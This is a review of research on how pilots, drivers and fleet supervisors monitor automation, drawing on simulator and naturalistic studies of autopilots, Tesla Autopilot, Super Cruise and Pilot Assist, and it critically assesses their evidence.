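These experiments can show what causes a change in looking because the experimenter alters one condition and holds most others fixed. The same student watched the same pointers with and without the window, so neither the student nor the pointers can explain the difference. People supervising constant and variable automation faced the same kinds of malfunction at the same overall rate and under the same instructions. In ordinary work, an operator with more reliable automation usually also has a newer system, different training and different duties.

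A drawback of laboratory experiments is that the experimenter sets conditions that an operator's job would otherwise set. Participants in the flight simulation, for example, learned the importance of each task from their instructions. The experimenter also decides how long the task lasts. The Delft videos lasted 60 or 90 seconds, the flight sessions 30 minutes and Mackworth's watch two hours. None of these experiments can show what happens after months on the job, or whether the findings hold at work.

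The rate of events is the hardest of these to change. With 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, automation that caught 99.9% of them would miss one about every ten and a half hours. Participants with the better constant automation faced 20 failures each before it was switched off. Observing that many at 99.9% reliability would take more than 200 hours per participant. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could do harm even with automation that is between 99% and 100% reliable, but the automation they tested was at most 87.5% reliable.

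## Simulator studies of pilots, drivers and people supervising several vehicles

In a good simulator, researchers can observe trained people doing something close to their own job and choose when a fault occurs. Many such studies have used airline pilots, usually one or two dozen per study. Supervising a fleet of vehicles is hardly an established job yet, so volunteers act as operators in those studies.

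### Pilots and the mode display

An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and small labels on the main flight display show which ones are controlling speed, heading and vertical path. The 747 study by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, in which nine pilots looked at a wrong label and did nothing about it, aimed to find out how pilots lose track of these modes. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, asked whether pilots scan the displays poorly or know too little about the system to expect the right mode. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, while an experimenter played the other pilot.

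In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), the pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the main flight display, 25% at the navigation display and only 2.5% at the mode labels. That small share still allows frequent checks, because 2.5% of an hour is 90 seconds, or about 225 glances at an average of 0.4 seconds each. This works out to one glance every 16 seconds if the pilots spread them evenly, though they may well have bunched them.

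Three times during the flight, the experimenters changed a label to a mode that didn't belong in that phase, without changing what the aircraft did. Each time, 10 to 12 pilots looked at the labels. Only one of them noticed anything wrong, and only once, so pilots missed the error in about 97% of the 30 to 36 cases where they looked.

This was a harsh test, because pilots mostly check an autopilot by its effects on airspeed, altitude and attitude, and all three were correct. The mode that kept the aircraft from descending was a fairer test because it did affect the flight, and most of the pilots still failed to correct it.

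Pilots' memories show the same preference for what the aircraft is doing. In a 2001 study that Sarter reviews, Diez and colleagues interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during a simulated flight and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position quite accurately. They could say whether a mode was on, but not which one.

Pilots also fail to look at many ordinary mode changes. Björklund and colleagues (2006) recorded 418 mode changes in twelve one-hour flights in a Boeing 737 simulator. According to Sarter, pilots looked at the mode label within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes and within 10 to 20 seconds of another 13%. They never checked the other 40%. Whether the pilot or the automation had caused the change made no significant difference. An article published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots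 did not detect 30–40% of changes, even though the display briefly draws a green box around each new mode.

The 40% miss rate in Björklund's study seems to be an average for individual pilots, not for crews. The flying pilot checked 56% of the changes and the monitoring pilot 65%, so at most 35% were missed by both. If the pilots checked independently, both would miss only about 15% (0.44 × 0.35). The second pilot is therefore a much better safeguard if the two don't tend to miss the same changes.

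### When both pilots look at the same instruments

Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, looked at how crews share the work. Seventeen Boeing 737 crews from two UK airlines flew arrivals at Heathrow in a full-motion simulator. They flew with the autopilot on and off, and each pilot took both roles. Jarvis analysed 375 seconds of each arrival for 32 of the 34 pilots. The table shows how long they looked at the attitude indicator, which gives the aircraft's pitch and bank, and at the main navigation display:

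| | Attitude indicator | Navigation display |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, autopilot off | 213 s (57%) | 18 s (5%) |
| Flying pilot, autopilot on | 48 s (13%) | 52 s (14%) |
| Monitoring pilot, autopilot off | 58 s (16%) | 36 s (10%) |
| Monitoring pilot, autopilot on | 40 s (11%) | 50 s (13%) |

When the autopilot was on, both pilots moved their gaze from attitude to navigation, although one might expect the monitoring pilot to cover whatever the flying pilot has less time for. Their combined time on the attitude indicator fell from 271 to 88 seconds. Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring. He suggests that in some accidents that investigators blamed on inadequate monitoring, both pilots may have been actively monitoring the same place.

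Jarvis uses the SEEV model to explain why pilots look at the attitude indicator less when the autopilot is on. The autopilot doesn't make the indicator less salient or harder to look at, so pilots must expect less from it or value it less. They rarely see anything there that they need to act on. The UK aviation regulator advises pilots to monitor the instruments just as they would when flying by hand. Jarvis considers this unrealistic because pilots would have to keep overriding what experience has taught them.

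Jarvis's explanation is plausible, but it's less clear that the shift is dangerous. Total looking times don't show whether both pilots neglected the attitude indicator at the same moments. If each pilot looked at it independently of the other, at least one of them was looking at it about 22% of the time, even with the autopilot on. Jarvis didn't measure the gaps between looks or whether the crews missed anything.

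In some phases of flight, the two pilots divide the monitoring between them. In studies that Sarter reviews, the flying pilot mostly looked out of the window during take-off, while the monitoring pilot looked at the outside view, the airspeed and the engine display. Their monitoring also complemented each other's when they abandoned a landing and climbed away. Crews seem to divide the monitoring when the pilots' tasks clearly differ, and the tasks differ less clearly while the autopilot flies a routine arrival.

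When pilots look at a display also matters. In another study in Sarter's review, Zaal and colleagues (2021) gave 19 first officers in the monitoring role four challenges, such as meeting a restriction at a waypoint. Those who succeeded shifted their gaze towards the display that mattered for each challenge, while those who failed showed no clear shift.

### Deriving fan-out

An airliner has two people to watch one aircraft, while a fleet supervisor may have to watch many vehicles alone. A simple estimate of fan-out uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. Each vehicle goes through a cycle of NT + IT seconds and takes up IT seconds of the operator's time. The number of vehicles that fit is:

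Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a vehicle runs alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5. The operator helps five vehicles for 30 seconds each, which fills the 150-second cycle.

Now suppose each interaction adds 15 seconds of waiting, while the operator notices the request, finds the right vehicle and works out what is going on. The interaction then effectively takes 45 seconds, and 120/45 + 1 is about 3.7, so the operator can handle only three vehicles.

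This calculation assumes that the operator can't do anything else during the 15 seconds, which is reasonable if they are working out what happened. But if a vehicle is waiting because the operator is helping another one, the delay takes up none of the operator's time. The operator could still handle five vehicles, though each would be idle for 15 seconds in every 165. A designer needs to know what causes the waiting before deciding how many vehicles to remove.

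The formula also assumes that vehicles need help one at a time, on a fixed schedule. In practice, several vehicles sometimes need help at once, and some requests take longer to handle than others.

Thirty seconds is a realistic interaction time for some kinds of remote help. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 people resolve filmed traffic situations in which an automated car had asked for help. On average, they took 28 seconds to tell the car what kind of obstacle it faced, 34 seconds to draw a path around it and 36 seconds to set waypoints. These differences weren't statistically significant, but with a neglect time of 120 seconds, an interaction time of 28 seconds gives a fan-out of five and 36 seconds gives four.

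### Choosing which robot to help

Operators can have enough time and still spend it on the wrong vehicle. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues studied this with a simulated search mission (*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, 2011). Sixteen people each supervised teams of two, four, six and eight robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch as many of 22 objects as they could from a maze, and the operator lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. To pick up each object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for searching a camera image.

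Scores were highest with four to six robots and lower with eight, even though an operator with eight could leave two outside. Three people did so, but most sent in too many and then spent the last minute steering robots that carried nothing towards the exits, often too late. The drop in scores therefore came partly from how operators chose to use their attention, which the fan-out formula doesn't include.

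Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, had already argued that predicting a team's performance takes three kinds of measurement:

- how much an interaction improves what a vehicle does
- how the vehicle's performance changes when the operator leaves it alone
- how well the operator allocates attention among the vehicles

Measurements of only two of these didn't predict performance well enough. For the last one, the model uses the time operators take to decide which vehicle to help and the probability they choose each vehicle in a given situation. A computer then simulates the mission. Using data from one condition of a study with 64 people, the model predicted reasonably well how teams would perform with a different interface or more capable vehicles.

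Researchers can also use the simulation to search for a better way to allocate attention. Crandall and colleagues divided the mission into eight one-minute periods and ranked the possible states of a robot in each. An operator following the ranking always helps the robot whose state ranks highest first. The calculation assumes that nothing else changes when people change their priorities. This is a strong assumption, because someone following unfamiliar advice may take longer to switch between robots or handle each one less well.

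After trying such advice with a second group of operators, Crandall and colleagues concluded that a model should guide operators' attention rather than dictate it. Small changes in the operator or the surroundings could make the model much less accurate, so operators needed room to use their own judgement.

### Monitoring without intervening

Published estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, Underloaded or in Control*, attribute much of the disagreement to studies that mix monitoring with intervening. At Coventry University, they had 24 participants do only the monitoring. Participants watched three, five, seven and nine cars drive around a simulation of Coventry, with 15 minutes for each number of cars. If a car seemed stuck, they assigned it to a separate remote operator, who in theory took over.

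Participants' situation awareness was highest when supervising five cars, and they monitored best with five to seven. They could manage temporary surges to nine without doing significantly worse. With only three cars, they tended to micromanage and called for interventions the cars didn't need.

An operator can monitor more vehicles than they can both monitor and intervene in. If each vehicle needs a one-second look every 10 seconds, monitoring takes 10% of the operator's time per vehicle, so they could monitor ten. In the fan-out example, interactions take 30 seconds out of every 150, or 20% of the operator's time per vehicle, so an operator who only interacted could handle five. An operator who does both spends 30% of their time on each vehicle and can handle only three.

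Intervening also keeps the operator from watching the other vehicles. In the Coventry simulation, a typical stop lasted about 20 seconds, so an operator busy with one car for 30 seconds could miss another car's stop entirely.

Estimates based only on interactions can also be far too high. Each Coventry car presented a situation that might require help about once every 10 minutes. If each situation had taken 33 seconds to resolve, roughly the average in the study by Nick and colleagues, the fan-out formula would allow about 19 cars. Yet participants' awareness peaked at five cars. The formula assumes that watching takes no time, which works only if the vehicles reliably signal when they need help.

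Even if one person can monitor five to seven cars, a company may need more than one employee for that many, because somebody also has to do the interventions. The participants were also role-playing with video recordings, for 15 minutes at a time. The study supports any exact number less well than it supports the general finding that monitoring can suffer from too few cars as well as too many.

### What happened when an alert didn't appear

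In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) describe a test they built into the same experiment. Each car's video had a coloured border that normally turned amber once the car had stood still for 10 seconds. In each trial, they left the border unchanged for one car's last event. They expected this to make participants miss more cars that needed help.

Participants intervened more often, both in situations meant to prompt an intervention (p = .004) and during long stops that required none (p = .002). In signal detection terms, they became more willing to act, but there was no clear evidence that they got better at telling which cars were stuck.

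Bogg and Birrell think that a stationary car creates a tension people want to resolve, and that they would rather act than wait. On this account, the amber border reassured participants that the car was aware of its situation. The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while a car was picking up or dropping off passengers, stops that took 45 seconds on average.

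A less psychological explanation is that participants suspected a fault. They had learned that a green border meant the car was moving. If the border stayed green while the car stood still, the car seemed not to have detected that it had stopped, so calling for help was sensible. The test event was also always the last one for that car, so participants may have behaved differently because it came late in the trial. To separate these explanations, one could compare participants who never see amber borders with participants who are used to them.

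Either way, the alert was associated with fewer necessary interventions as well as fewer unnecessary ones, so a designer who counted only the unnecessary ones would mistake it for a clear improvement. The car's text messages had a more straightforward effect. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the car requested it and held back 94% of the time when it didn't.

### Four hours with little to do

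Participants in the Coventry study had something to judge at least every few minutes. Cummings and colleagues (2013) studied much quieter work in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Participants supervised a simulated team of unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

The participants spent almost half of the time distracted, and became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He switched back to the task at regular intervals, which was just enough for him to help the automation when necessary.

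The sampling theories would predict this. If a system needs input every 20 minutes and each request stays open for a while, an operator gains little by watching the screen between requests. One person's success is weak evidence for recommending the strategy, though, and the strategy would work much less well for a fault that does harm within seconds. Still, this case suggests that total time distracted is a poor measure of how well someone supervises.

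### Drivers when control changes hands

A driver can also go from having little to do to being fully occupied within seconds. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, recorded the gaze of 34 drivers in a real Peugeot 308 surrounded by screens. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, which prompts the driver to take over when necessary. A tablet showed messages about the automation and had a button for changing modes. Unlike participants in most earlier studies, the drivers had no other task, such as reading.

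Cai and colleagues compared the share of time drivers spent looking at each area in manual mode, in automated mode and during the two kinds of transition, handover and takeover. In the table, 1.0 means the same share as in manual mode, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences from manual mode.

| | Automated | Handover | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| View through the windscreen | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8* |
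| Tablet | 1.6* | 8* | 9* |
| Speedometer | 0.3* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Central mirror | 1.6* | 4.5* | 3.6* |

During a takeover, drivers looked through the windscreen about a quarter less than in manual driving and looked far more at the tablet and the mirror. Checking the mirror makes sense for someone about to drive again. Drivers looked at the tablet partly because the experimenters put the messages there. Looking at the tablet increased ninefold, but drivers hardly looked at it in manual driving.

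With the automation on, drivers looked at the speedometer only a third as much. The paper's text states the opposite at one point, but the statistical results consistently show a decrease. Drivers who no longer control the speed have less reason to check it, much as pilots look less at the attitude indicator when the autopilot is on.

Surprisingly, Cai and colleagues found that drivers looked through the windscreen about as much in automated mode as in manual mode. They cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 75% of the time in manual driving but only 41% in automated driving. Cai's drivers had no other task and little else to look at, which may explain much of the difference. The two studies also defined their areas of interest differently. Cai and colleagues combined the road with the landscape on both sides, so looking at a field counted the same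 as watching the car ahead.

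## Observation of operators using deployed systems

Naturalistic studies record people during their ordinary use of a system, without a set task. Researchers use them to see what drivers do on a real commute, where they have phones, passengers and coffee, and decide for themselves when to switch the automation on. The drivers in Cai and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, had no other task to distract them.

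### How a naturalistic driving study works

Researchers install cameras and recorders in a volunteer's own car or in one they lend the volunteer for a few weeks. MIT's AgeLab, which worked on several of the studies below, films the driver's face, the cabin, the instrument display and the road ahead. A recorder also collects data from the car's internal network on the car's speed, the driver's use of the controls and whether the automation is on. The volunteer gets some training and then drives as they normally would.

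Trained annotators then label where the driver is looking, often in every frame of video recorded at 30 frames a second. They also label what the driver's hands are doing and any other activity, such as eating or using a phone. This takes so long that researchers often label only short stretches, such as the ten seconds before and after the automation switches off. The labels are coarser than eye-tracking data, and darkness or sunglasses can make it impossible to label where the driver is looking.

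Researchers compare how the same drivers behave with the automation on and off. This stops a habitual texter from distorting the result, because that person is on both sides of the comparison. But drivers choose when to engage the automation, so the two sides can differ in other ways. In a hypothetical example, a driver looks away from the road 10% of the time in heavy traffic and 20% of the time on an empty motorway, whether or not the automation is on. The driver spends an hour in each, using the automation for 12 minutes in traffic and 48 minutes on the motorway. The driver's eyes are then off the road 18% of the time with automation and 12% without it, although the automation has had no effect.

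In a field test with an in-car eye tracker, Morando, Victor and Dozza (*A reference model for driver attention in automation*) found that drivers' glances varied with the light and with whether there was a car ahead, as well as with the automation. Researchers can reduce this confounding by comparing only similar roads and traffic, but they can't randomly assign when drivers use the automation, because the study would no longer be naturalistic.

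### Longer looks away with Autopilot

In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019), ten people commuted in a Tesla Model S on a busy interstate for a week. The researchers asked them to use Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, as much as they felt comfortable. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, they made longer single glances, and there was also an increase in the longest total time their eyes were off the road during a cluster of glances.

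Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation makes drivers more willing to take an occasional very long look away from the road. Such a look would barely change a dwell share, since ten seconds is only 0.3% of an hour's drive.

Alberto Morando and his colleagues at MIT measured these long looks in the time around 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on the highway for non-critical reasons, and used the data to build a statistical model of glances. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* reports that the most frequent and longest off-road glances with Autopilot active were down or to the centre stack, the area of controls and screens in the middle of the dashboard. Of these glances, 22% lasted more than two seconds. The figure in manual driving was 4%, according to Ulitskaya's Cars.com report, *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot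 Engaged, Study Finds*, which mistakenly describes the 290 disengagements as 290 people.

With Autopilot active, drivers also made fewer driving-related glances away from the road ahead, such as to the mirrors. The length of their on-road glances hardly changed, so they didn't make up for the long looks away by watching the road for longer in between.

The difference between 22% and 4% may overstate the effect of Autopilot, because the data come from around the moment when drivers decided to take control. Someone about to leave the motorway has a reason to put their phone down, so drivers may be more attentive in the seconds after taking over than they are during an hour of manual driving.

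It is hard to tell from recordings of the start of an Autopilot session why drivers' attention changes. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* describes 16 Tesla owners driving in free-flowing highway traffic. Their glances down and to the centre stack increased immediately after they engaged Autopilot, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. A vigilance decrement takes minutes to develop, so it can't explain a change this quick. Either the automation freed the drivers to do something else, or they engaged it because they already wanted to. In the second case, some of them might have picked up their phones even without Autopilot, with worse consequences.

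### When Super Cruise hands back control

Drivers usually choose when to switch Autopilot off. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, studied what happens when a hands-free system switches itself off. Fourteen people each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month. Its Super Cruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks that they are watching the road.

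Over 5,514 miles with Super Cruise engaged, the system told drivers to take over 265 times, or about once every 21 miles. The researchers analysed the 187 cases in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds. The table gives the average share of glances in the ten seconds before and after the request:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 80% | 69% |
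| Instrument cluster | 6% | 24% |
| Down or to the centre stack | 8% | 3% |

Drivers looked at the road less just after the car issued a takeover request. They were probably trying to find out why it had issued the request and what it was still doing. They also seem to have dropped other activities, since looks down and to the centre stack fell by more than half. Their gaze moved between areas 43% more often, mostly back and forth between the road and the instruments. The 85th percentile for the length of a look at the road fell from about 6.6 seconds before the request to 1.8 seconds after it.

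Drivers returned their hands to the wheel much sooner than they returned their eyes to the road. They had been driving hands-free 78% of the time, but most had at least one hand on the wheel within 1.5 seconds of the request. Their looks at the road started to recover only after 6.1 seconds, and were still below their earlier level. Judging recovery by the hands alone would have missed this lag of more than four seconds.

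This was not necessarily dangerous, because Super Cruise kept steering until the driver took over, and in 89% of cases the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, stayed on. Drivers with their hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those already holding it. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 18 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds, which matters only if the car can't drive safely on its own for that long.

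The result agrees with Cai and colleagues' simulator study, in which drivers looked far more at a tablet during takeovers. Both cars showed information about the automation on a display away from the road, so drivers had to look there to understand the request. Putting the explanation closer to the driver's line of sight might reduce the effect.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

If automation makes people complacent, their behaviour should change as they get used to it. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and MIT tested this with 29 drivers who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024, *Rinse and repeat*). The car's Pilot Assist system combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The researchers recorded visual-manual tasks, such as eating, grooming or handling a phone, and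 whether the driver had both hands off the wheel, but they didn't code gaze.

The car changed during the project because the dealer installed two software updates. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows the percentage of highway driving time that each group spent on visual-manual tasks:

| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
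|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| Group B | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 | 0.6 |
| Group C | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 | 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B multitasked less with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second fortnight they multitasked more than three times as much. This looks like growing complacency. Group C multitasked about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start and hardly changed.

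The last column of the table is a reason for caution about Group B's 24.7%, which comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people and so represents roughly nine minutes of activity. Nearly all of that activity was eating, drinking, grooming and similar tasks, while use of phones and the car's controls fell from 6.7% to 1.3%. With so little data, one or two long meals could have produced much of the increase.

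In the second fortnight, but not the first, all three groups multitasked more with Pilot Assist than without it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises the study without making this distinction. Over the whole month, weighted by hours driven, groups A and B each spent about 11% of their Pilot Assist time on visual-manual tasks, compared with 14% and 12% of their manual driving time. Combined visual-manual activity was statistically significantly higher with Pilot Assist than in manual driving in only two of the six comparisons, for group B late in the month and group C early in it.

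Group C's results rest on more data, about 26 hours of driving with Pilot Assist. But besides giving group C different software, the researchers had recruited its members for high highway mileage, and their training stressed the benefits of the automation, while the training for groups A and B stressed its limits. About three-quarters of group C's extra multitasking across all driving modes came from holding a phone, which a driver can do while watching the road. *Rinse and repeat* therefore provides stronger evidence of a link between automation and occupied hands in some groups than of a link between automation and looking away from the road.

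The effect on steering also varied between groups. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* covers an earlier analysis of the group A drivers. In it, Reagan reported that once these drivers were used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. In the later analysis, group A's hands were off the wheel for 6.2% of the second fortnight with Pilot Assist, about four minutes in total. Group B never took both hands off the wheel in that fortnight.

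### Learning how to answer a reminder

Most partially automated cars have a driver monitoring system, which warns drivers who seem inattentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people adapt to these warnings. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded their driving for a month, including 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

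At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by whether the driver moved the steering wheel slightly. If it detected no movement, it showed a silent reminder to do so, with a flashing blue light. A driver who didn't respond within about 15 seconds got louder and more conspicuous alerts. Eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The table shows how this changed over the month:

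| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

By week 4, drivers triggered 26% more first-stage reminders than in week 1 but let 64% fewer escalate. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how the alerts worked and used the time between them to do other things. By week 4, drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

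Drivers' behavior changed more than the rise in reminders suggests. Autopilot often issued a reminder when the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. These cases made up 80% of reminders in week 1 and 43% in week 4. If those percentages hold for all reminders, the number issued while drivers had no hands on the wheel more than tripled, from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles.

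It is less clear that drivers learned the system's exact timing, although IIHS wrote in its summary that they did. Throughout the month, drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand on the wheel, far less than the 15 seconds available. They could have learned only that a small nudge makes the reminder go away. In 126 cases, drivers moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands. Toggling a dial on the wheel also dismissed the reminder.

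The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it, while looks at the central screen rose from 12% to 32%. A reminder lasted about three seconds, so drivers spent about 0.6 seconds less looking at the road and mirrors during each one. They then returned almost to their earlier pattern. This brief distraction is worthwhile if the reminder regains the attention of a driver who has stopped watching, but it has no benefit if the driver was already watching the road with one hand resting on the wheel.

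The share of time drivers spent looking off the road around first-stage reminders was 9 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after them, so this doesn't show how attention changed over whole trips. They had no usable gaze data for 32% of the first-stage reminders, 58% of those that escalated and 11 of the 16 lockouts, so the data were least complete for the most serious events.

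One person accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so the fall from nine to one a week mostly reflects a change in that driver's behavior. Three of the four people who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, which suggests they hadn't understood the penalty. Lockouts may be useful for the few drivers who ignore everything else, but this is too little evidence to say how well they work.

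### Studies that found little difference

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) followed 30 new users in five models of car for six to eight weeks. As in the Tesla study, the drivers triggered more warnings as they gained experience. They also did more secondary tasks over time, whether or not the automation was on. Strayer and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have become comfortable multitasking in that particular car.

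This result makes studies that only follow drivers using automation harder to interpret. Everyone in Mueller's study was new to both the Tesla and Autopilot, and without a comparison to manual driving, the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two. The Volvo study included that comparison, but its three groups changed in different ways.

Strayer and colleagues also measured mental workload by how well drivers responded to small signals while driving. Workload was higher with automation than without it, which may mean that new users paid more attention when the car was steering. After six weeks of practice, workload had fallen on the easier stretch of road. A short test of beginners could therefore miss a problem or show a benefit that wears off.

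Another MIT study, from 2019, identified 8,682 "tricky situations" in 323,384 miles of driving, about a third of it on Autopilot, according to *MIT Study*, a post by Rei on the technology news site Slashdot. Drivers anticipated 90.6% of these situations and responded in time to another 4.5%. The rest were classed as "other", and there were no slow responses or missed detections. The researchers concluded that drivers' trust in Autopilot did not significantly reduce their ability to supervise it.

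Drivers can take long looks away and still respond in time if they choose safe moments for those looks. But this result depends on how the researchers found the 8,682 situations. If they started from moments when a driver took over, the data would leave out any danger that nobody noticed. Even with no failures in those situations, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 2,900, at the 95% confidence level. That rate could mean many crashes for a system that millions of people use.

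### Looking away more and crashing more

People who own a Tesla or volunteer to drive one may differ from other drivers. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, one user described looking away for 15 to 20 seconds to answer emails on familiar roads. The same person used to read a newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda Civic, and said, "I've actually always done that even without a Tesla." Another claimed to have driven 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up, which would take nearly 40 minutes at 70 miles an hour. The interviews show that some users regard not looking at the road as normal, though the 44-mile figure should not be taken literally.

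With only ten or fifteen people in a study, a few such drivers can change the averages. Recording many glances or reminders doesn't solve this problem, since even the 3,858 reminders that Mueller and colleagues recorded came from just 14 people. Volunteers also know that a camera is filming their face, which might make them behave better than other drivers, although one was still locked out 12 times.

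A reliable increase in looking away doesn't by itself show that driving has become more dangerous. Suppose drivers using automation are four times as likely as manual drivers to be looking away when the car ahead brakes hard. They are still safer overall if the automation brakes properly on more than three-quarters of the occasions when they are looking away, but glance recordings don't measure how often it does.

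Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the longer people look away, the more likely they are to crash, and argue that this probably applies to partial automation too. It may, especially for hazards that the car fails to detect. But we can't assume the risk is the same size as in manual driving, because the car handles some hazards and adds failures of its own. IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure. The naturalistic studies covered too few miles to measure it by counting crashes.

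### Newer systems and city streets

Most of these recordings come from highways, and the cars whose age is known date from 2017 to 2020. Newer systems also drive in cities, where drivers have more to watch and less time to react.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled a much larger set of recordings that includes city streets. It has 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The recordings come from cars running openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software, and its users contributed many of them. Openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips, and the car's own system was driving in the rest. The clips contain road video and vehicle data, but not the driver's gaze.

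Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers that led straight into a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. A study that starts timing at disengagement would make these drivers seem to notice later than they did. Some of this delay between action and disengagement may be mechanical, however, because a system can stay on until the driver presses the pedal or turns the wheel hard enough.

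In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A car that is already closing needs time to slow down, so a driver who takes over at what seems the last safe moment has taken over too late. For the same reason, the lower times after disengagement don't show that taking over made things worse.

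Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car closed in on the one ahead faster than a human driver would have allowed, according to a model fitted to their own braking. Many must have been watching the road closely enough to notice. The recordings can't show how many others weren't, because drivers who don't look up don't take over.

Tesla publishes figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its system for city streets and highways, to support requests for regulatory exemptions. *Article 39* reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with the system in 2025, and 74–84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla's own figures measure the car and the driver together. Emergency braking could become rarer because the software drives more smoothly, even if the driver never looks at the road. Measuring supervision would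 require comparing where drivers were looking when the software made mistakes.

MIT's naturalistic research is also continuing. MIT AgeLab's *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (2026) lists phone use, interaction with infotainment screens and alcohol impairment among its research priorities. Drivers also use phones and infotainment screens during manual driving, but they can do so for longer when their hands are free.

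### One controller for two airports

Operators of systems other than cars are harder to record in the field, partly because an experiment must not endanger the people who depend on the operator. Li, Kearney and colleagues (2018), in *How Much is too Much on Monitoring Tasks?*, recorded air traffic controllers who ran two Irish airports at once, Shannon and Cork, from a control centre in Dublin about 150 miles away. The controllers handled live traffic, but both local towers stayed fully staffed and ready to step in, though they never needed to.

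The controllers wore an eye tracker while they watched 14 screens showing the view from the airports' cameras. They also had a radar display, a radio panel and a set of electronic flight strips, which are on-screen records of each flight that controllers update as it moves. In some exercises they directed ground traffic at both airports, in others they handled the runways and nearby aircraft, and in others they did both jobs. The table shows the average number of fixations in a 60-second sample from each exercise:

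| | Ground traffic | Runways and aircraft | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 65 | 39 | 26 |
| Flight strips | 17 | 43 | 57 |
| Radar | 19 | 32 | 24 |
| Radio panel | 3 | 12 | 2 |

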